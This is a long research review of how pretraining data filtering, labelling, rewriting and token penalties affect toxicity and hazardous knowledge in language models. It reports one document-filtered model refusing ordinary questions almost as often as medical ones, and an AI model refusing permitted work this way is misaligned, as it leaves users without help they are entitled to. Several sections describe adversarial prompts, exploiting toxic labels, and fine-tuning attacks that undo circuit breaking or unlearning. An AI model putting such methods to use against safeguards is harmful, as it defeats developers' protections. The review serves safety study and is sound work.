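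The human ratings also showed that Perspective made the opposite error, scoring non-toxic text as toxic. People judged a far smaller share of the continuations it scored above 0.75 to be toxic once the model had been detoxified. After the strongest measures, most of these high scores were false alarms. About 30% of the strictly filtered model's continuations with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

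This is the problem of rare toxic pages on the web again, now in a model's output. Imagine a classifier that flags 80% of toxic continuations and 1% of harmless ones:

| Per thousand continuations | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 100 | 5 |
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 4 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 29% |

The measured number falls from 89 to 14, a drop of 84%, while the true number falls by 95%. False alarms can therefore make an automatic test understate a filter's success. The test can also overstate it when the filter and the test miss the same text. Only human ratings can show which error is larger.

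The false alarms can also create apparent differences between groups. When DeepMind's team prompted its strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human annotators found similarly low levels of toxicity in both sets of continuations.

Human annotators don't always agree either, and DeepMind's agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.49. Gehman and colleagues' own judgments matched Perspective's ratings 88% of the time on 100 human-written documents and 80% of the time on 100 texts written by GPT-2, so the classifier may be less reliable on machine-written text.

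The 5.2% fall that Longpre and colleagues found doesn't depend on Perspective's grading, because the identification tests have their own labels. Their word-list experiment used a different filter and still reduced toxic generation, although Perspective may respond to the same words. The exact size of a reduction is harder to trust. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring with a later version of Perspective changed the ranking of 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks.

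### Whether the differences survive post-training

These experiments tested base models or models fine-tuned for one task, but most people use models that have been through post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a filter by how the model behaves after post-training.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed models through later stages of training. They rated training documents with the safety classifier that Minder and colleagues later applied to the Olmo 3 mixture. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K's math problems, which are unrelated to safety. At each stage, they measured the share of harmful requests or prompts for which the model produced the harmful content.

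After the instruction stage, a model pretrained on ordinary data and one whose pretraining included rewritten and labelled harmful text both complied with harmful requests at rates near zero. The difference between them returned after the mathematics training, when the ordinary model began to comply much more often. Post-training can therefore hide a difference between base models without removing it.

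Filtering alone did not reduce compliance with harmful requests. After all three stages, the model pretrained on ordinary data complied with 38.8% of them, while one pretrained only on the documents rated safest complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model hadn't learned how to respond to harmful text because it had never seen any. But they did not train a control on an equally small random selection of documents, so having less training text may also have contributed. Complying with a request for fraud instructions is also different from writing abuse, and a filter could reduce one without reducing the other.

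Other recent work also finds limits to how much filtering improves behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that versions of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing discussions of misbehaving AI improved a model's behaviour less than adding stories about AI behaving well.

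The models in these controlled tests of toxicity filters had at most 1.7 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. Mohri and colleagues found that poor text harms larger models less, so a toxicity filter could affect general ability differently in a model that large. Larger models might also learn to recognise abuse from fewer examples, in which case filtering would harm that ability less, but none of these experiments tested this.

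## Keeping, labelling or rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Longpre and colleagues found that deleting toxic text can make a model worse at recognising abuse, so several teams have looked for ways to use the text without producing a toxic model. A developer can keep the text and correct the model afterwards, label it, have a language model rewrite it, or penalise the model being trained for predicting the tokens that make the text toxic.

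### Adding 4chan posts to C4

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* argues for training on more toxic text, on the grounds that post-training can then remove toxic behaviour more easily. The argument starts from how a network stores what it learns. A language model seems to represent many concepts, or features, as directions in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while reading. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and changing one feature disturbs others. The entanglement of a feature i measures the worst of this overlap:

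entanglement of i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Each v has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose the toxicity direction is at 80° to the politics direction and at 60° to the slang direction. The cosines are 0.17 and 0.5, so the entanglement is 0.5, and pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it half a unit away from slang.

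The researchers first trained a tiny four-dimensional network on 12 kinds of sequence. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. When four of the kinds were rare, their features were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of these four, the entanglement of their features fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. The researchers infer that a model trained on a corpus with little toxic text will store toxicity along directions shared with more common concepts.

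They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan making up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture and kept the amount of C4 text the same in every run. General ability hardly changed. With equal numbers of training tokens, the MMLU score was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.1% with 10% and 32.8% with 20%. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that all but the smallest models can tolerate a good deal of poor text.

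The evidence that toxicity became less entangled in these larger models is indirect. It comes from probes, simple linear classifiers trained to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using a model's activations. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and noticeably more accurate for a few parts of the network.

### Correcting the model afterwards

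Without correction, the models trained on 4chan wrote more toxic text. The researchers then tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They also tried activation steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) away from toxicity as the model writes. The table shows Perspective's average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

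| Correction | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
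| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Every correction left the model trained on 4chan less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone, although supervised fine-tuning made little difference. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank at higher proportions.

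However, strong steering raised the loss of the 4chan-trained model by 0.61, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the C4 model. By the entanglement argument, the 4chan model should have been harmed less, because steering along a better separated direction should disturb other features less. The same strength setting may push one model further than the other, so it is fairer to compare results at similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model both gave a loss of just under 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 compared with 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO gives better evidence for the paper's claim, because it made the 4chan model much less toxic on both tests at almost the same loss.

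The researchers also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts meant to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model, a difference of 15 out of 200 prompts that could be due to chance. Without steering, at least 80% succeeded against each model.

These models are small and were trained on less than 0.5% as much text as Olmo 3. The toxic text also came from a single forum, whereas developers filtering web data usually have to judge novels, news comments and arguments from millions of sites. 4chan posts differ from C4 in slang and conversational style as well as toxicity, so a control model trained on the same amount of harmless forum text would show how much of the benefit comes from the toxicity itself.

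### Related evidence on exposure to harmful text

The 4chan result still seems to lack a direct replication. In the closest related work, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. For the first 20% or 60% of training, some models were given only text rated safe. Rewritten or labelled harmful text and examples of refusals were then added to their training data. Other models were given this additional material from the start or never.

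The base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful prompts, and the models given the extra material after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the material came earlier. These results support the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful subjects. But most of this exposure came with explanations, refusals or warnings, so the results don't show that a developer should add raw abusive text.

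### Labelling toxic samples

Labelling toxic text lets a model learn from it while also learning to associate it with a warning. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested two kinds of label. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. Their first method, MEDA, puts "toxicity: 0.5" in front of samples that score at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of those that score below 0.1. The second, INST, uses sentences such as "This is a toxic post. Post:" or "This is a non-toxic post. Post:". INST labelled about 4% of all samples toxic and 31% non-toxic, and left the rest unlabelled.

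When someone uses the model, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed this label in training. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, called toxicity probability, fell by 61% with INST and 54% with MEDA across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones lowered it by 17%. With 8.3 billion parameters, it fell by 69.5% with INST and 19.6% with replacement.

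Without the label in the prompt, INST's reduction in toxicity fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than replacement achieved. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that adding the toxic label to a prompt makes the output more toxic, so anyone who knows the label can use it to get toxic text on purpose.

In the replacement experiment, models trained with harmless text in place of the toxic samples became about 2.5% better at detecting offensive posts, which also complicates the case against filtering. When the team deleted 2.5% of documents from a smaller model's data without replacing them, detection got 8% worse. Having less training text may therefore explain some of the harm that other studies attribute to losing toxic examples. But 2.5% of the documents is a small amount to have such a large effect, so the detection scores may be noisy.

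Labels worked much less well in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where they barely changed the score on RealToxicityPrompts. The implementation may explain part of the difference. The paper describes MEDA as adding the exact Perspective score, while Prabhumoye and colleagues used only two values. On one of their smaller models, exact scores reduced toxicity probability by 7%, compared with 36% for two values.

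### Labelling every sentence

A single label for a whole sample is crude if one insult appears among twenty polite sentences. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled each sentence separately, using a method they call conditional training. They scored every sentence with the Detoxify classifier, then put a special "good" token before those below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" token before the others. The model learned to predict the text together with these tokens.

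To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" token. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same method, explains that the program then sets the probability of both special tokens to zero. This stops the model from producing the "bad" token and continuing with the kind of text that usually follows it.

The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of The Pile. Conditional training lowered the average Detoxify score of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 without lowering accuracy on LAMBADA. It also worked better than filtering. Introducing the special tokens only for the last half or the last tenth of training reduced toxicity much less than using them from the start.

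Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke offensive replies and refine them over ten rounds. The model with conditional training remained up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising after the tenth round. Detoxify labelled the training sentences and also graded the output, as Perspective did for MEDA and INST, so these experiments have the same weakness as those that use one classifier for both filtering and grading.

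### Moving the label out of the text

Provocative prompts can overcome a label because the model reads both as one stream of text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a formula. If f is the kind of text the model is reading, then

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text), summed over every f

Suppose a model gives an insult a probability of 30% in abusive threads and 1% in polite ones. If the prompt leads the model to assign an 80% probability to the thread being abusive, the probability of an insult is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 24%. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change the model's behaviour by changing its estimate of f. If the developer sets f directly to "polite", the probability stays at 1%.

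Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has a separate input for f, which the part of the network that generates text can read but can't change. Instead of two labels, the developer has 844 features to turn on or off. The team derived these features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another model's activations into parts that people can often interpret. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide before pretraining which kinds of text are undesirable.

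MANCELLE-3B followed its settings more reliably under adversarial prompts than a comparable Pythia model. It also resisted such prompts much better than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, though it was trained on less than 5% as much text. These comparisons concern steering in general, so they don't show how much this design would reduce toxic output. The method also requires a new architecture and a new pretraining run, while MEDA and INST need only extra words in the data.

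### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting can keep a page's information while removing what makes it harmful. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to rewrite moderately harmful pages in formats such as lectures and podcasts, with explanations of the risks. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then used those dialogues to create "moral education" articles about why the request was harmful. The rewritten pages alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

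They also inserted a warning token at random positions in harmful text. During generation, the SafeBeam method estimates how likely the warning token is to come next after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half where the token is most likely and chooses among the rest by how natural they are. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after instruction training and further training on mathematics.

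| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tokens, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

When the team left pretraining unchanged and introduced the warning token only during instruction training, the rate was about 30%. The token worked much better when the model had learned it during pretraining. But the refusals and moral lessons resemble the responses that score well on the test, so the results are better evidence about refusing requests than about avoiding abuse in ordinary writing.

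A rewriting model can also add its own errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model turns a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a child asks about people "hanging from trees". The original page doesn't mention trees, and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post. The opening of the conversation also leaves out the year and the town. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of such text may pick up the rewriting model's mistakes and its tendency toward gentle explanations.

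### Rewriting sentence by sentence with HSPD

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to stay closer to the original. Their method, HSPD, first prompts a language model to rewrite a toxic passage. A second, smaller model, fine-tuned on toxic text, predicts the next token at the same time. If δ measures how far the two models' predictions differ, the strength of the correction is

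α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

When the models agree, α is 0 and the scores don't change. When δ is 1, α is 0.41. The program then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the rewriting model. With a larger α, it lowers more scores and lowers them further.

The program produces several versions of each passage and keeps the one with the highest value of

0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

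For example, a version with toxicity 0.05 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.875 and beats one with toxicity 0.20 and similarity 0.90, which scores 0.85.

The team rewrote a hate-speech dataset and fine-tuned existing models on the result. Toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and from 0.59 to 0.16 for Llama 2. Training GPT2-XL on text rewritten with the rewriting prompt alone, without the toxic model, lowered its score only to 0.48.

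The fine-tuned models also wrote more repetitively. GPT2-XL's output had half as many distinct three-word phrases for its length. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and its MMLU score fell by 2.3 points. Shao and colleagues warn that rewriting can flatten sarcasm, emotion and tone. They also found that it removed non-standard spellings, which are common in dialect as well as in abuse.

Preserving meaning is an odd goal for hate speech, because the meaning itself can be harmful. If a post calls immigrants vermin who steal jobs, a faithful polite version still blames immigrants for unemployment. Detoxify, which helped choose the rewrites and also scored the trained models, is unlikely to rate the polite version as toxic.

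The team suggests using the rewritten text for pretraining but tested it only by fine-tuning models that had already learned from toxic text. Trhlik and colleagues did rewrite toxic sentences before pretraining in their BabyLM experiment, but bias fell only a little.

### Penalising the tokens that promote toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* leaves the text unchanged and alters what the model learns from it. It uses influence functions to give each training token the score

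score = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(token)

Here g_toxic is the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make a set of toxic completions more likely, and g_safe is the same for harmless completions. The last term is the gradient of the loss on the token, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. A high score means learning to predict this token makes toxic completions more likely relative to harmless ones.

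Simply deleting high-scoring documents worked badly. Removing the top half of the data lowered toxicity by a third and raised perplexity by 21%. The method therefore selects individual tokens from the top 1% of scores, favouring documents with many of them, and adds the token on either side. It stops at 2% of the corpus and trains the model with

loss = −Σ ln p(ordinary tokens) + Σ ln p(selected tokens)

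Because of the plus sign, the loss falls without limit as the model gives the selected tokens lower probabilities. Cutting a probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 4.6, even though the token was already unlikely. This unlimited decrease may be one reason why the method makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

The team trained several models on 1 billion tokens for four epochs. These are the results for a model with 1 billion parameters:

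| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 18.7 |
| Removing text with banned words | 0.448 | 18.5 |
| Removing text that Detoxify flags | 0.357 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.433 | 19.1 |
| Influence-guided training | 0.065 | 22.2 |

Toxicity fell ninefold as measured by Detoxify, but the team had also used Detoxify to choose the toxic and harmless examples for the influence scores. When they graded the same outputs with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, which is better at spotting implicit hate, toxicity fell only 2.4-fold, from 0.563 to 0.230, still well below the 0.410 for Detoxify filtering.

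The same penalty also works on a finished model. Further training with it on up to 800 million tokens lowered toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%, so a developer may get most of the benefit without changing pretraining.

### Costs, detectors and what remains without the safeguards

None of these studies compares all four approaches using the same model, data and classifier.

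| Approach | Extra work | What the detector is for |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping toxic text | correcting the model after pretraining | finding directions for steering, if the developer uses it |
| Labelling | scoring the whole corpus | choosing every label |
| Rewriting | scoring the corpus and generating new text | choosing what to rewrite |
| Penalising tokens | computing an influence score for every token | choosing about 10,000 toxic examples |

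Rewriting probably takes the most compute. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 100 billion rewritten tokens in the study by Maini and colleagues took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. That is about a quarter of the compute needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Generating the same text would take only a tiny share of the compute needed to train a much larger model.

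Computing the influence scores with a 160-million-parameter model took 7.5 chip-hours per billion tokens. At that rate, scoring the whole Olmo 3 mixture would take about 44,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the time used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. But the larger Olmo 3 model has 200 times as many parameters as the scoring model, and the team only tested the scores on models about 7.5 times as large as the scoring model.

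A detector's mistakes do less harm in these methods than in a filter, because a harmless page wrongly flagged as toxic stays in the corpus in some form. But if a classifier labels harmless posts in African American English as toxic, a model that is trained on those labels and always prompted with the non-toxic one will avoid the dialect.

The approaches also differ in how the model behaves if later training or a determined user removes the safeguards. The evidence is strongest for rewriting. After training on mathematics, the model with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education complied with half as many harmful requests as the ordinary one. Adversarial prompts succeeded 22% of the time against the influence-guided model, compared with about 40% for an ordinary model. But the influence-guided model could still write toxic text, and it did so for every prompt when the researchers shifted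 its final activations in the opposite direction to the one they had identified with toxicity.

A model trained with labels is almost as toxic as an ordinary one when the label is missing. Without its correction, the model trained on 4chan is more toxic than an ordinary one. Keeping raw abuse is therefore riskiest for developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone can then run the model without steering or train the correction away.

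## Removing dangerous knowledge compared with removing toxicity

Developers who publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pretraining data. Since 2025, several teams have used blocklists and classifiers to remove one narrow subject, such as the parts of biology that could help someone cause mass harm. It takes more further training to teach these models the subject than to restore it in models that learned it and then had it suppressed. Researchers have found no such lasting effect from filtering out toxic and other harmful text.

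### A blocklist followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the largest open experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM. An annealing stage of 50 billion tokens followed, half of it web text and the rest mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction-style examples. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions, using the same number of tokens for each.

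The team built the blocklist by having a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had selected as related to the hazard. The final list has 6,178 terms. In the full pipeline, a document that contains at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, which decides whether to delete it. About 92% of the web documents never reach the classifier, so filtering adds less than 1% to the compute for training.

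The strict version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that the blocklist flags, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in annealing. A weaker version applies the same rule in the main stage but uses the classifier to review the annealing documents, which lowered the share deleted there to 5.0%. The blocklist favours recall over precision. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its precision is probably lower on the open web.

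The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. Guessing at random gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. The researchers therefore also reported scores on the 868 questions left after dropping those that three other models could all answer without seeing the question.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weaker filter |
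|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, 868 questions that are harder to guess | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| MMLU | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| LAMBADA | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.2% | 55.8% |

On the harder questions, the filter removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the strict filter had a similar effect. In a version of the test where the models couldn't compare the four answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. General ability hardly changed, and part of the small drop on MMLU may come from its questions on virology and genetics.

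### Further training and information in the prompt

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the expert-selected papers. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

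An attack of this size needs little computing power, since it took about 17 hours on two chips. The researchers think finding good training text would be harder for an attacker. They note that even the WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering gave almost no protection when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the summary first. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still use dangerous information that it finds online, although the extra risk may be limited because a person could run the same search. Circuit breaking prevented models from using information in the prompt this way, so the two defences complement each other. However, fine-tuning combined with a prompt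 containing the information defeated both defences, even when they were used together.

The team also tried adding false documents about the subject, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. But fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their test scores, perhaps by familiarising them with the vocabulary.

*Deep Ignorance* treats slow relearning as a sign that the information is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this, arguing that even complete filtering doesn't determine how easily a model learns the subject later.

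Suppressing a subject during pretraining, as well as filtering it out, may make it harder to relearn than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. They filtered the corpus and added training steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, much as influence-guided training does with toxic tokens. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did after filtering alone.

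### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest matched text against a list of names, and the one that used the most compute prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules. The team had no labelled documents, so it tested the classifiers on answers that Claude had written to harmless and harmful questions. Prompted Claude had the best F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94.

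Running Claude on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the small classifier scanned everything. In one variant, the team added the prompted version of Claude as a second step. A model pretrained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Claude had scored well.

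The small classifier worked better alone. It lowered accuracy on the harmful-knowledge test from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. As a share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, the reduction is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. The team drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. Less training text therefore can't explain the result, though it might explain those of the toxicity experiments by Longpre and colleagues. But even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, and the team left testing resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

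### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence concerns the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to process the full corpus. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model is neither shown the token nor trained to predict it.

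Researchers trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical papers, the token-filtered model was better at predicting papers in biology, a closely related subject that the researchers wanted the models to retain.

To measure how much each filter held back learning, they calculated

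slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

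The training method acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, so the slowdown may overstate how much knowledge the model lacks. But the largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their performance did not drop noticeably in subjects outside biology and medicine.

Token removal also resisted fine-tuning better than an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a trained model's representation of the subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo token removal as to undo RMU. For document filtering, the figure was 1.5 times, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reports for its document filter. The two studies used different models, attacks and subjects. Medicine also appears in far more kinds of writing than a narrow branch of biology, so a document filter may miss more of it.

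Even a few errors in the labels weakened the filter considerably. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier in larger models, but made the models worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses, although in their tests filtering worked better as models grew.

### What developers disclose

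OpenAI's 2025 model card for its open-weight model says that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Documents that leading developers published in 2026 are less specific:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data processing pipeline and gives the reduction of personal information as its only example of filtering.
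- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". It lists methods for finding illegal content but doesn't mention hazardous knowledge.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "deduplication and classification" without explaining what the classifiers look for.
- Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* lists data filtering as the first of several protections in its Muse Spark model.

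None of these descriptions gives the amount of text removed or the effect on the model. The developers may do more than they disclose. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright.

Any filtering Anthropic did has not removed all dangerous knowledge from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company relies on safeguards around the model to block such help, and relaxes some of them for vetted users of Mythos. Rathi and Radford suggest instead giving the public a filtered model and trusted users one with the full knowledge.

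Filtering is more common for models trained on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left certain viral data out of training, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

### Why a fact may be easier to remove than an insult

A model can't infer an isolated fact from general knowledge. If only three web pages give the year in which a village bridge opened, a model trained without them can't reliably give the year. But a model trained without any insult comparing a family to rats can still write one, because it has learned both words, how comparisons work, and, from harmless text, that people dislike rats.

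*Deep Ignorance* makes a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove it. A propensity, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge. The researchers present this as speculation, and suggest it could explain why exposure to bad text sometimes makes a model easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment, while exposure to dangerous facts seems to have no such benefit.

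*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that keyword filters and blocked websites can remove particular facts or historical events fairly easily, while removing a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated classifier. The paper warns that someone could use the same tools to keep a model ignorant of politically inconvenient facts.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because facts aren't always isolated. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. It proposes putting a special token before hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, much like the labels other teams have tried for toxic text.

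### Which parts of the explanation have been tested

There is good evidence that filtering can keep a model largely ignorant of a chosen subject, at least in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on tests that use harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. The evidence that toxicity behaves differently is weaker and comes mainly from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models from Maini and colleagues. Filtering for toxicity and other harms gave little protection against fine-tuning, and the filtered model was much more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to prompts that included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

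This result fits the hypothesis, but the test measured compliance with harmful requests rather than abusive writing. The models were also about a quarter the size of those in the biology experiment and had been instruction-trained, so the type of content was not the only difference between the experiments.

Toxicity filters have an immediate effect. The strictest filter tested by Longpre and colleagues halved toxic generation, and the biology filter halved the model's advantage over guessing on the harder questions. The two measures aren't comparable, but neither result suggests that filtering works only on facts. The proposed difference is how well the effect survives further training and adversarial prompts.

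None of these studies directly tested whether models can produce abuse by combining ordinary words. Models trained on filtered text still write toxic passages, but the filters missed a good deal of toxic text, so the models could have learned from what was left. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting an invented style of abuse in a clean corpus, removing every example, and testing whether a model trained on the rest still produces it.

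The need to recognise abuse is better established. Several toxicity filters made models worse at identifying it. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical knowledge does not always make models similarly worse at recognising medical questions. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

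The researchers suggest that the model only has to detect that a question contains unfamiliar words. Toxic text lacks this clue because most of its words also appear in harmless text. To test part of this idea, they trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. One would expect this if the filtered models had learned to recognise unfamiliar text without understanding the subject.

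The part of the explanation about toxicity is still a conjecture, because Rathi and Radford filtered only medical text. To compare the two directly, researchers could remove a set of facts and a kind of abuse from the same corpus, then measure how much further training it takes to bring each back.
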